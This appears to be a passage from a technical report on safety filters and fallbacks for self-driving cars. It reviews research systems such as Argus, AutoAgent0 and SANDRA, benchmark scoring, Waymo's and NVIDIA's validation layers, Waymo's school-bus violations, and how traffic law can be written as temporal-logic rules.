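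The description of this run gives 1.5 seconds as the time when the second car stops braking, but later gives 3.5 seconds as the time when it finished and control went back. The 3.5-second figure matches another run, in which the same car brakes from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds and slows to 4 metres per second. In that run, merging in front is no longer safe once the braking ends, so the goal-aware fallback merges behind the first car instead and still reaches its spot, this time 120 metres from the start.

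Eberhart and colleagues report no collisions in any of their simulations, and say the car always reached the shoulder when nobody braked. They do not report how many simulations they ran, or how often the car reached its spot in the runs with braking. The two runs they describe show only that it can recover the goal after an interruption. The absence of collisions adds little to the proof, since the simulated cars behaved as the proof assumes.

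A safety filter can also have several layers of fallback. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) ranks a car's behaviours, such as following the lane, changing lanes or parking near the goal, by preference. The software takes a trajectory from the preferred behaviour and passes it to a verifier. If the trajectory fails, the software tries the next behaviour. An experimental learned planner can come first, followed by a more conservative one, and another layer can continue the last command to bridge a brief failure. The last option is an emergency stop, which does not have to pass the verifier because the car must always have an action available. This exception is practical, but it means that in the worst situations the car relies on an action that may not have passed the verifier. The paper reports a lower risk of accidents in driving simulations.

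### When to end the trip

A car with several fallbacks still needs a rule for choosing among them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review research on this problem and distinguish filters that preserve the task from those that end it. A car can keep going if small corrections can keep it safe, for instance when another driver cuts in. It should end the trip when severe sensor degradation, a mechanical failure or a traffic conflict it cannot resolve makes continuing infeasible.

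The two kinds of filter have different mathematical aims. A filter that preserves the task has to keep the car in a safe set forever. One that ends the task also has to bring it to a minimal risk condition in a finite time. If x_k is the car's state at step k, there must be some step K such that

x_k ∈ X_safe for 0 ≤ k ≤ K, and x_k ∈ X_MRC for all k ≥ K

The first part requires the car to be safe on the way to its stopping place, and the second requires it to stay there. Both sets depend on the mode, meaning what has gone wrong. After a sensor fault, X_MRC might contain only places on the shoulder. If a person is trapped under the car, X_MRC should contain only the car's current position. Cruise's car had stopped in that position but then drove on because its software had identified the wrong mode.

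Most methods for ending a trip assume that the car has correctly identified its operating mode. Zheng and colleagues call these methods reactive because they respond after the car has observed or reliably inferred a change. They are usually used for faults inside the car, where the priority is to stabilise it or stop it quickly. Their weakness is that the car may detect the change too late for any response to keep it safe.

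Proactive methods plan for several possibilities before the car knows which is true, as Da's overtaking strategies do. They suit uncertainty about other road users. However, they cover only the possibilities the planner includes, and each added possibility requires more computation.

On this reasoning, most of Waymo's cars did not need to end their trips at the dark junctions, because nothing in them had failed and they had a rule for crossing. The exceptions were cars that had lost their connection or could not identify who was directing traffic. When the city asked residents to keep the streets clear for emergency services, ending trips became the right decision for the whole fleet, even though each car could still drive.

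A car is rarely certain of its mode, so it also needs to decide how much doubt to accept. The review gives 95% as an illustrative confidence level at which a planner might treat another driver's intention as settled. A single threshold like this would work poorly for fallbacks because some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose that moving with a person under the car is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. The car should then pull over immediately only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 1,000. A 95% threshold would allow a 5% chance, which is 50 times too high. If a remote worker can look within seconds, waiting does very little harm.

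The fallback must also still work after the fault that triggers it. One project in the review tested a "blind safe stop" for a car that has lost all external positioning, using only sensors for wheel speed and steering angle. Another computes a path to a safe stop for a car that can turn only weakly because its power steering has failed. Carmakers can instead duplicate the brakes and steering, as Mercedes-Benz does in Drive Pilot, but this adds cost and weight. These measures work best for faults that appear suddenly. A sensor that drifts slowly out of alignment may never cross a clear threshold, and the car may react late or switch back and forth between modes.

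Understanding an unfamiliar scene is harder still. Zheng and colleagues describe a method that uses a large language model in two stages. A fast test detects that something is unusual, and a slower stage then reasons about how to respond. Meanwhile, the planner keeps several fallback trajectories possible until the slower stage finishes. The method's developers have tested it on perception failures in a driving simulator and on landing quadrotors. The planner can guarantee that each fallback trajectory is physically feasible, but the language model chooses among them, and the evidence that it chooses well is only experimental.

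## Testing a filter and reading what manufacturers disclose

A safety proof applies to a model of the car and the street, so engineers still have to test the filter they build. The basic experiment is to drive the same routes with the filter on and off. A good planner rarely makes mistakes that the filter must correct, so engineers inject faults. In earlier tests, researchers deleted a vehicle from the planner's detections, used planners that steered at random or, for Synergistic Simplex, replayed commands recorded on an empty road. Engineers should also inject faults into the parts that the filter relies on, such as by slowing the brakes or shortening the lidar's range, because planner faults don't test those parts.

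The number of crashes on the road also depends on how often faults occur, which such tests cannot measure. Suppose a planner overlooks an obstacle in the car's path once every 10,000 kilometres and the filter prevents 95% of the resulting crashes. The car would then crash once every 200,000 kilometres. If the planner overlooks obstacles ten times as often in rain, the car would crash once every 20,000 kilometres in rain, even though the filter still prevents 95% of these crashes.

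### What to record besides collisions

Engineers should count all interventions and estimate how many were false. In a simulator, they can copy the scene at the moment of an intervention and let the planner keep control in the copy. If the planner's action is acceptable there, the intervention was false. Engineers cannot tell this from the filtered run alone, because that run does not include what would have happened without the intervention.

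False interventions can outnumber necessary ones even in a very good filter. If the planner in the example needs the filter once every 10,000 kilometres and the filter brakes unnecessarily once every 1,000, ten of every eleven interventions are false. Each false intervention may surprise the driver behind. Route completion and travel time show how much the interventions disrupt the passenger's trip.

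The longest delay matters more than the average, because the proof requires an answer at every step. A filter that runs 20 checks a second and misses the deadline on one in 1,000 will miss it about once every 50 seconds.

Researchers seldom report how much time the car spends outside the proof's assumptions. Miao and colleagues came close by measuring how often the true state fell outside their predicted range. Engineers could also log how often a driver ahead brakes harder than b_max or the road has less grip than the model assumes. If a car has no collisions but spends 5% of a test outside the assumptions, the proof doesn't account for its safety during that time.

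### A parked car never crashes

A filter that never lets the car move would have a perfect collision record. *AutoAgent0* (2026) shows how a real filter, from October 2026, approaches this extreme. The filter gives each proposed trajectory a score between 0 and 1 and admits it if the score reaches a threshold. Its developers tried several thresholds on the same 34 simulated routes.

| Threshold | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time | Successful routes |
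|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 22 |

Judged by collisions alone, the strictest threshold is the best choice, but with it the car fails to arrive on more than a third of the routes. The developers chose 0.43. Thresholds of 0.40 and 0.45 led to four and five collisions, so the low count at 0.43 may be partly luck. Even if there were no collisions on 34 independent routes, the true rate could still be as high as one route in twelve, at 95% confidence.

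### At-fault collisions and drivable area in nuPlan and NAVSIM

nuPlan and NAVSIM are public benchmarks that are built from recordings of real traffic and combine several measurements into one score. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers use them. nuPlan can run the planner in a closed loop, where each action changes the situation the planner faces next. NAVSIM tests a single trajectory of a few seconds against the recording, in which other road users do not react to the car.

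Both benchmarks penalise at-fault collisions, broadly those the car causes. The car is not penalised, for example, when another vehicle drives into it while it is standing still. Without this exception, a planner that stopped early would lose points whenever a recorded vehicle drove through the spot where the car had stopped. Both benchmarks also use the map to check that the car stays within the drivable area.

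NAVSIM combines these measurements as follows:

score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for drivable-area compliance. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a zero in either makes the score zero. TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time before a possible collision, EP measures its progress along the route, and C measures comfort. These three form a weighted average, so a good value in one can make up for a bad value in another.

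A collision severely lowers the score for that scene, but the benchmark averages over all scenes. Suppose planner A drives perfectly in 95 scenes and hits a pedestrian in five, for an average of 95%. Planner B never hits anyone, and its only flaw is that it makes 80% of the expected progress. It scores (5 + 4 + 2)/12, or 92%, in every scene and ranks below planner A.

A perfect score would not guarantee safety either, because it only shows that each trajectory was safe against what other people did in the recording. Online verification covers everything they could lawfully have done. The earlier plan to drive around the parked van would pass if the cyclist kept her speed in the recording, although she could have accelerated. A trajectory can also pass when it ends in a state from which the car can no longer stop in time, if the crash would come after the last simulated second.

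In their review, Guan and colleagues report that safety-aware scores like NAVSIM's predict a planner's performance in closed-loop simulation better than its distance from a human driver's path does. The scores and closed-loop simulation still rank some planners in opposite orders, so the review recommends using both.

### Argus: fewer crashes, but still several per kilometre

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, describe a switching filter for end-to-end systems, which are neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a driving plan. The filter, published in November 2025, works as follows:

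1. A separate neural network turns camera images into a map of the surroundings, seen from above.
2. The monitor predicts where the car and everyone else will be over the next three seconds. It enlarges the predicted outlines of vehicles over time to allow for errors.
3. It looks for a coming collision, a missed stop signal or a car that has stalled. If four of the last five checks find a collision or a missed signal, or if the car stays stalled, the fallback takes over.
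4. The fallback plots a path around stationary obstacles. It sets the speed with the intelligent driver model, a formula that traffic researchers use to describe how people follow other cars.
5. The planner regains control after 20 checks without a hazard.

The researchers tested Argus with three planners on 220 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. They also ran a version that received the true positions of other road users from the simulator. A route counts as successful if the car finishes in time without a violation.

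| Planner | Successful routes, alone | Successful routes, with Argus | Collisions per km, alone | Collisions per km, with Argus | Collisions per km, with Argus and true positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Argus roughly halved the collisions and more than doubled the successful routes. It also improved Baidu's Apollo software more than REDriver did, an earlier method that repairs trajectories. Apollo's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for violations, rose from 37 out of 100 to 52 with REDriver and 61 with Argus.

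The paper's headline figure, a 150% average improvement in driving score, overstates the benefit. It is the mean of a 54% gain on the short routes and a 247% gain on 20 long ones. On the long routes, UniAD's score rose from 0.50 to 2.11 out of 100, and no planner finished a route with or without the filter.

Wang and colleagues also state a formal guarantee, which holds if perception and the motion model are accurate. The last column of the table gives results with exact positions, which test part of that condition. The car still had about four collisions per kilometre, so most of the remaining crashes have a cause other than position errors. One possible cause is the prediction, which assumes each vehicle will keep its current steering and acceleration, and so is wrong when a driver changes either. The argument about the fallback also covers only two failures, hitting something ahead and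 stalling. Some of the crashes may have been other drivers' fault.

The fallback's settings are another reason for doubt. The researchers set the braking parameter of the intelligent driver model to 20 metres per second squared, about twice what an ordinary car can achieve on a dry road. A higher value makes the model brake hard later. A real car with these settings could brake so late that it would need more braking force than its tyres can provide.

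To measure false interventions, a takeover was counted as necessary if it came within three seconds before a violation. On average, 64% of takeovers were necessary, and Argus took over before 94% of violations. Tests on ten routes with UniAD show the trade-off between unnecessary takeovers and missed violations. When a single warning was enough to trigger a takeover, the filter missed no violations, but only 30% of takeovers were necessary. Requiring eight warnings in ten checks raised that share to 60%, but the filter then missed half the violations.

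The 64% figure would be much lower in ordinary traffic. The test routes are full of hazards and the planners are bad, so a takeover is fairly likely to be justified. With a planner that errs once in 10,000 kilometres, nearly all takeovers would be false unless the filter became far more selective.

Delay would also be a problem on the road. One check took 365 milliseconds on average, most of it spent building the map from camera images. A car that ran its checks one after another would need about 1.5 seconds to collect four warnings. At 10 metres per second, it would travel about 15 metres in that time.

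### AutoAgent0: recovering instead of only braking

Argus falls back on a fixed driving formula, whereas AutoAgent0 lets a language model choose a recovery manoeuvre. AutoAgent0 leaves the driving planner unchanged. A separate detector with its own lidar and radar finds obstacles, and a rule-based verifier scores the planner's trajectories. If none passes, a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, picks from a library of 15 manoeuvres, including creeping forward, reversing and passing an obstacle on the left. Ordinary software calculates the trajectory, and the verifier scores it like any other. If the verifier rejects it, the model receives the reason and can choose again, with up to three calls in all. If nothing passes, the car brakes.

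The main test used Fail2Drive, a set of 200 CARLA routes, half of which contain unusual situations such as animals on the road. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 choosing the manoeuvres, AutoAgent0 raised UniAD's success rate from 32% to 69%, SparseDriveV2's from 63% to 83%, and BridgeDrive's from 85% to 90%. The following table shows what each part of AutoAgent0 contributed with SparseDriveV2.

| Configuration | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
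|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With verifier and braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected list of obstacles | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| With recovery manoeuvres and true positions | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The verifier with plain braking prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because the car got stuck. Adding recovery manoeuvres got more cars to their destination but nearly tripled the collisions, because a car is more likely to hit something when driving around a blockage than when waiting behind it. The full system had the best driving score, 80 out of 100, so anyone who compared only the scores would miss the increase in collisions. It still started a recovery about 20 times per kilometre.

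Some of the improvement comes from better sensing. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 use only cameras, whereas the filter adds lidar, radar and detectors trained in the same simulator. Its developers did not measure how much the trained detectors alone contributed.

Several competing filters were tested around SparseDriveV2 with the same detector. On 160 routes, the success rate was 64% without a filter, 56% with RSS and 84% with AutoAgent0. This is a poor test of RSS, because its braking command replaced the planner's trajectory only if the command had a higher benchmark-style score. Braking could lose points for lack of progress, which a real safety filter would not allow. In one scene with animals crossing the road, RSS called for braking, but the planner's trajectory had the higher score and the car hit the animals.

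AutoAgent0 uses the same kind of score to decide which of its own trajectories to accept. Its formula is close to NAVSIM's but replaces comfort with lane keeping and adds another veto for pedestrians. A trajectory that fails the time-to-collision test for a vehicle can still score (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.58, and pass the threshold of 0.43. With SparseDriveV2, the verifier checks only the end of the trajectory against the map, so a plan that cuts across a pavement and returns to the road can pass.

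A check based on this score can also reject a sensible plan. A trajectory that ends on the shoulder gets half marks for drivable area and, if the lane is 3.5 metres wide, none for lane keeping. Its score is then at most 0.5 × 10/12, or about 0.42, which is just below the threshold, so a car that relied on this check could not pull over there.

*AutoAgent0* states that admitting a trajectory does not establish that the car will avoid collisions or stay on the road for all of it. The last-resort braking has even less support, because it does not have to pass the verifier. Spieker and colleagues made the same exception for their emergency stop. In Simplex, by contrast, engineers verify the final fallback most thoroughly.

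The simulator also paused while the language model worked. In a separate timing test, Opus 5 took a median of 4.7 seconds to answer, during which a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 47 metres. A real car would have to brake or stand still while it waited, so the tests do not show that the model could help in an emergency, though it could still help a car that has already stopped behind an obstacle. On a second benchmark, NavSafe-∞, the filter raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 49% to 64%, but the share of driving that met the comfort limits fell from 93% to 76%.

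Both filters fit the pattern that Guan and colleagues found in their August 2026 review, where most public work on end-to-end driving offers empirical improvements in safety but few formal guarantees. They ask researchers who use a safety filter to report what triggers it, how often it intervenes and how it affects progress, comfort and violations. They leave out most commercial systems because the manufacturers publish too little technical detail for comparison.

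### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the layer that verifies the planner's trajectories as "AI-based". The layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Most research filters leave out traffic law.

The layer has the same position in the car as a Simplex monitor, but it does not appear to be simple. Waymo mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among its techniques. These are useful because a geometric check cannot interpret a police officer's hand signal, but engineers cannot verify such a checker as they would a stopping-distance formula. If the learned components could add restrictions but never override the fixed limits, the design would keep part of the Simplex argument. It is unclear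 from Waymo's description whether its layer works this way.

The validation layer's independence is also uncertain. In its December 2025 account of the same architecture, Waymo said that its foundation model, the large model behind its driving software, produces both the trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". The software in the car mirrors this model's structure. If the validation layer relies on those signals, an error in the model could produce a bad trajectory and also keep the layer from detecting it, just as errors in shared features can corrupt the detection of both lanes and obstacles.

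Waymo's testing uses a simulator and a Critic, which looks for bad driving in the records. Both come from the same foundation model as the driver. If that model represents a type of situation badly, the simulations might leave it out and the Critic might miss it too. Real driving partly remedies this, because a crash happens whether or not the model could have predicted it.

Waymo's strongest evidence is its record on the road. In December 2025, after more than 100 million miles without a human driver, Waymo reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. No research filter has comparable evidence. But the figure describes the whole car, so it could reflect an excellent planner with a weak validation layer or a mediocre planner with an excellent layer. Neither post gives an intervention rate, which would help distinguish these cases, or evidence that anyone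 has verified the layer. The layer's coverage of traffic law is incomplete, since Waymo cars have illegally passed stopped school buses.

Waymo also has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its head of onboard software argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt favour a company with its head start.

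### Two driving systems in a Mercedes

NVIDIA's driving system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA is closer to classic Simplex. NVIDIA says an end-to-end AI system does the core driving while a classical safety system runs in parallel to add redundancy and limits. The car has level 2 driver assistance, so a human driver must supervise it constantly and is the final fallback.

In TechInformed's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), the company's chief executive says that a "policy and safety evaluator" hands control to the simpler of the two systems when confidence is low. This resembles a Simplex monitor, but it switches based on confidence rather than recoverability. A network that has missed a van may be entirely confident that the road is clear, while a monitor that calculates the stopping distance from an independent lidar would still brake.

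The tests of AutoAgent0 included a filter that triggered on the planner's uncertainty. With this filter, the success rate fell from 64% to 46%, and in one scene the car hit a pedestrian because the warning was too brief to trigger the filter. The filter used a crude measure of uncertainty, and NVIDIA's evaluator may be much better, but the result is still a reason to ask what else the evaluator checks.

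The classical system is probably more independent of the AI than Waymo's layer is, because NVIDIA describes redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. It is simpler than the AI but much more complex than a controller that only brakes, and so harder to verify. NVIDIA lists several outside assessments:

- TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, certified its cybersecurity process.
- Its operating system, DriveOS 6.0, conforms to the strictest level of ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics.
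- TÜV Rheinland, another testing company, assessed the driving software against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems.

The third assessment is the most relevant, but none of them is a published proof that the classical system can take over safely from every state in which the evaluator might activate it. The CLA also had the best overall result of the 49 models that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, tested in 2025. That result covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking in set scenarios, but does not separately measure the switch between the two systems. NVIDIA's announcements contain no intervention rate.

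The distinction will matter more as the driver's role shrinks. NVIDIA describes the same combination for the new Mercedes S-Class, which is designed to be ready for level 4, where the car must handle its own failures. NVIDIA's newer *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing the company's Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks" but doesn't explain how they work.

### What other makers could publish

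According to Axios, Tesla and Wayve are developing single networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Their cars may also have a filter, since a filter can check a steering command as well as a trajectory. Mobileye has published the formulas of RSS, so anyone can examine the rule and recalculate the required gaps. To judge a Mobileye car, you would also need to know which parameter values it uses, how it measures the gaps and what it does when they become too short.

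A manufacturer could publish its intervention rate without revealing how its network works, but the rate alone would be hard to interpret. Suppose two fleets each report ten interventions per million miles. In simulation, nine of the first fleet's ten interventions prevented a crash, so its planner makes serious mistakes and needs the filter. None of the second fleet's did, so its filter only caused unnecessary braking. To interpret the rate, readers would also need the number of necessary interventions, the crashes in which the filter failed to act, and the conditions in which the fleet drove.

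## Traffic law and right of way: decisions a collision check does not judge

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, which in the United States means other drivers must stop and wait. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration), the car stopped at first but then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and past the stop arm on the other side.

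The car hit nobody, and in a statement quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said that it drove slowly and kept a safe distance from the children. A filter that checks only for collisions and road edges would probably have allowed this. But the law on school buses requires drivers to wait, which protects even children they cannot see, such as one about to run out from behind the bus.

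### A recall, and violations after it

Waymo gave the cause of such violations in its December 2025 recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 cars. Waymo designed its software to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release that reached much of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way, breaking the more important rule to stay stopped.

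The filing lists 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo added that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions were fully working while the cars drove past. The error was the decision to go, which better collision avoidance would not have corrected.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the cars so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, Texas, including at least four since the update.

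One of the later cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children on the morning of 12 January. Four human drivers went past the bus. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". The car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and a sixth vehicle followed it, but nobody crashed.

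On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency found most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents fell between November and March. The lack of citations also doesn't show that there were no violations, because somebody has to notice a violation and report it.

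The causes of the incidents after the update are not public, and finding them is one aim of NHTSA's query, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo says its validation layer checks every trajectory against traffic law, but it has not published what that layer did in these incidents. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo when a car may pass a stopped school bus, what part remote assistants play in that decision, and how the software reached its decision in each incident. The same questions would help anyone judging a filter from outside.

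Waymo says it is confident that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Waymo's cars committed two dozen in about half a school year, or roughly 50 a year, which is 0.5% of the human total. They therefore did better than the average driver only if they made up more than one in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country, but without a figure for Austin, nobody outside the company can check the comparison.

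### Turning a law into a formula

To catch such decisions, a filter needs the law in a form that a monitor can evaluate. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, show the translation for the German rule on safe distance. It takes four steps:

1. Start from the legal text. The German road traffic regulation says that drivers must generally leave enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.
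2. Replace vague words with quantities. "Enough" becomes a distance d that depends on both speeds, the driver's response time and how hard each vehicle can brake.
3. Define predicates, which are statements about the scene that are either true or false. One is *precedes*, which is true if the other vehicle is ahead. Another is *keeps_safe_distance*, which is true if the gap is larger than d.
4. Join the predicates in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic.

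The result is

G(precedes → keeps_safe_distance)

G means "always" and the arrow means "if … then", so the formula means that at every moment, if another vehicle is ahead, the car keeps a safe distance from it.

The distance d is the RSS distance without the allowance for speeding up during the response time. Lin and colleagues set the response time to 0.4 seconds and the car's own braking limit to 6 metres per second squared. If both vehicles drive at 20 metres per second and the one ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared, d is 16 metres. The half-the-speedometer rule gives 36 metres. Both are attempts to define "enough", and a car can satisfy the formula while a police officer thinks it is far too close.

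The translation also omits the word "generally". If another driver cuts in, the gap becomes too short through no fault of the car behind. The full version of the rule makes an exception for this, but Lin and colleagues leave the exception out of their example for simplicity.

A rule for school buses could look like this:

G(bus_stopped ∧ signals_active → ¬passes_bus)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A filter with this rule would have held back the cars in the recall if it had detected the signals, whatever caused the planner to drive on. In the January case, it would have needed a source for *signals_active* other than the remote assistant.

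Researchers have formalised quite a lot of traffic law this way. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* lists temporal-logic versions of German motorway rules and of provisions from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, as well as a machine-readable version of the Highway Code. Temporal logic can also measure how well a car complies. For the safe-distance rule, one measure is the gap minus d, which is positive when the car obeys the rule and negative when it doesn't. A monitor can track this number and act before it reaches zero.

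### Checking a language model's choice of manoeuvre

SANDRA uses these formulas to check a language model that chooses manoeuvres. The name refers to the filter as well as the paper. At each decision, it works as follows:

1. Software describes the scene in words, including the road, the weather, the car's speed, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.
2. The language model ranks a few manoeuvres from best to worst. Each combines a speed choice (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane choice (follow the lane, or move left or right).
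3. Software turns each manoeuvre into a formula. "Accelerate" means that the acceleration is always above 0.2 metres per second squared. "Stop" means that the car eventually reaches a standstill and stays there.
4. The filter joins this formula to the traffic rules and computes the car's reachable set, the states it could get to while obeying all of them and avoiding other vehicles. If the set becomes empty at any time step, the manoeuvre is impossible, and the filter tries the next one.
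5. The first manoeuvre that passes goes to a trajectory planner, which searches only inside the reachable sets. If none passes or the model answers too late, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

The sets are slightly too large because computing them exactly is generally infeasible. An empty set therefore proves that the manoeuvre is impossible, but the car may be unable to carry it out even when the set is non-empty. The guarantee against collisions depends on the fail-safe trajectory, as it does in other forms of online verification.

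In the main test, GPT-4o ranked manoeuvres for 800 urban scenes from recorded traffic. On average, at least one of its top three passed the collision check in 99.8% of scenes. This is a good result for a general-purpose model not trained for driving, but it does not measure compliance with traffic law. Lin and colleagues left the traffic rules out of this test because many of the recorded human drivers had broken them. The check used the recorded movements of the other vehicles, which a real car would not know in advance. It also looked only one second ahead, in 25 steps of 0.04 seconds, and few manoeuvres cause a crash that quickly.

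A second experiment supports putting the rules into the check. Lin and colleagues added the three traffic rules to GPT-4o's prompt in plain language, but this made it only slightly easier to find a safe manoeuvre among the model's first choices.

### What the rules changed in closed-loop tests

In the closed-loop tests, SANDRA drove in a highway simulator where each decision changed what happened next. Lin and colleagues compared it with DiLu, an earlier system in which a language model draws on remembered driving experience, with no formal check afterwards. They predicted other vehicles' movements either as the single most likely path or as every position the vehicles could reach. They also ran the filter with and without three rules, on safe distance, braking hard without a reason and the speed limit. The table gives averages over 30 runs on a crowded four-lane highway, each lasting 30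 time steps unless the car crashed first.

| System | Runs without a crash | Steps with a safe distance | Steps with no violation or crash | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 12.1 | 8.0 | 95 m |
| SANDRA, most likely paths, no rules | 73% | 17.5 | 10.9 | 94 m |
| SANDRA, most likely paths, with rules | 97% | 27.2 | 19.9 | 68 m |
| SANDRA, all positions, no rules | 100% | 21.4 | 14.1 | 89 m |
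| SANDRA, all positions, with rules | 100% | 27.7 | 20.9 | 70 m |

The distances count only runs that the car completed.

In the fourth row, the car never crashed but obeyed all three rules in fewer than half of the time steps, so avoiding collisions was not enough to keep it legal. When the check included the rules, the car obeyed all three in 70% of the time steps. Some violations were unavoidable because most of the simulated runs began with the car already too close to the one ahead.

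When the car obeyed the rules, the fail-safe action was in control 27% of the time, up from 7%, and the car covered about a fifth less ground. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the emergency braking needed at the start to open a legal gap. Traffic that starts at legal distances would probably need less of this braking.

Each run lasted six seconds, so the last version's 90 runs add up to nine minutes of driving. They covered three kinds of highway, with only ten random starting conditions on each, repeated three times. The simulator had no emergency manoeuvre, so the researchers used a stronger version of its "slower" command as the fail-safe action. The results are useful for comparing the versions with each other, but there were too few runs to estimate a crash rate.

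The language models in the study, GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and the smaller Qwen3 (April 2025), are old by now. Newer models would probably rank manoeuvres better. Training on highway recordings had already made both models' first choice safe in more than 99% of scenes. The guarantee doesn't depend on which model is used.

Speed is a bigger obstacle, because GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds on average to answer, while the filter's check took only 0.03 seconds. The filter could check all 12 combinations of speed and lane before GPT-4o answered, so the model is useful only if it ranks the safe combinations better than a simple rule would. A small version of Qwen3 answered in 0.7 seconds, which is closer to what a car needs.

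### An intersection with no lawful option

Lin and colleagues work through one case in which the rules left the car no choice. A car approaches an intersection with traffic lights in a German town, at 7.7 metres per second and already slowing down. The user has told it to drive faster. GPT-4o suggests three manoeuvres:

1. Accelerate and move to the right lane. The reachable set is empty after 2.4 seconds, because every position left to the car overlaps the vehicle ahead. A check that looked only one second ahead would not have found this.
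2. Keep the speed and move to the right lane. This also leads to a collision.
3. Decelerate and stay in the lane. This avoids every position that the other vehicles could reach.

The third manoeuvre is safe but fails when the filter also checks the traffic rules. The car is going too fast to avoid a collision by braking gently if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. To satisfy the safe-distance rule, it would have to brake hard, which would break the rule against braking hard without a reason. No listed option satisfies both rules, so the car follows its fail-safe trajectory and stops.

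Stopping is defensible, but the reasoning behind it is odd. Suppose the vehicle ahead drives at a steady 5 metres per second and the gap is 6 metres. With the values used above, the required distance is 6.5 metres. If the self-driving car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the required distance shrinks faster than the gap, and the car is legal again after half a second. This is sensible driving, but it violates the formula. G means "always", and the gap is already half a metre too short at the first step, so even the hardest braking cannot satisfy the formula.

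Engineers could write a more forgiving rule, for example that whenever the gap is too short, it must be long enough again within two seconds. But a planner could then repeatedly follow too closely for 1.9 seconds and drop back for an instant, so the engineers would need another rule to prevent that.

The fail-safe stop also counts as lawful only by definition, because the one reason SANDRA accepts for braking hard is that the car is carrying out a fail-safe action. If another driver hit the car from behind, a court would more likely ask whether something on the road made the braking necessary, and it may not accept that the software found no other option. The three rules do not cover traffic lights or right of way, so the filter could not have judged the most important decisions at an intersection.

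### When rules conflict

SANDRA's filter requires all the rules to hold together, so if one rule is impossible to satisfy, the whole set is too. The alternative is to rank the rules, as a rule book does, and look for the manoeuvre with the smallest violation. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends such rankings to trajectories with uncertain outcomes.

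*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a planner that compares manoeuvres by how badly they break the highest-priority rule, and considers the next rule only if there is a tie. This ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing the second letters only when the first letters are the same.

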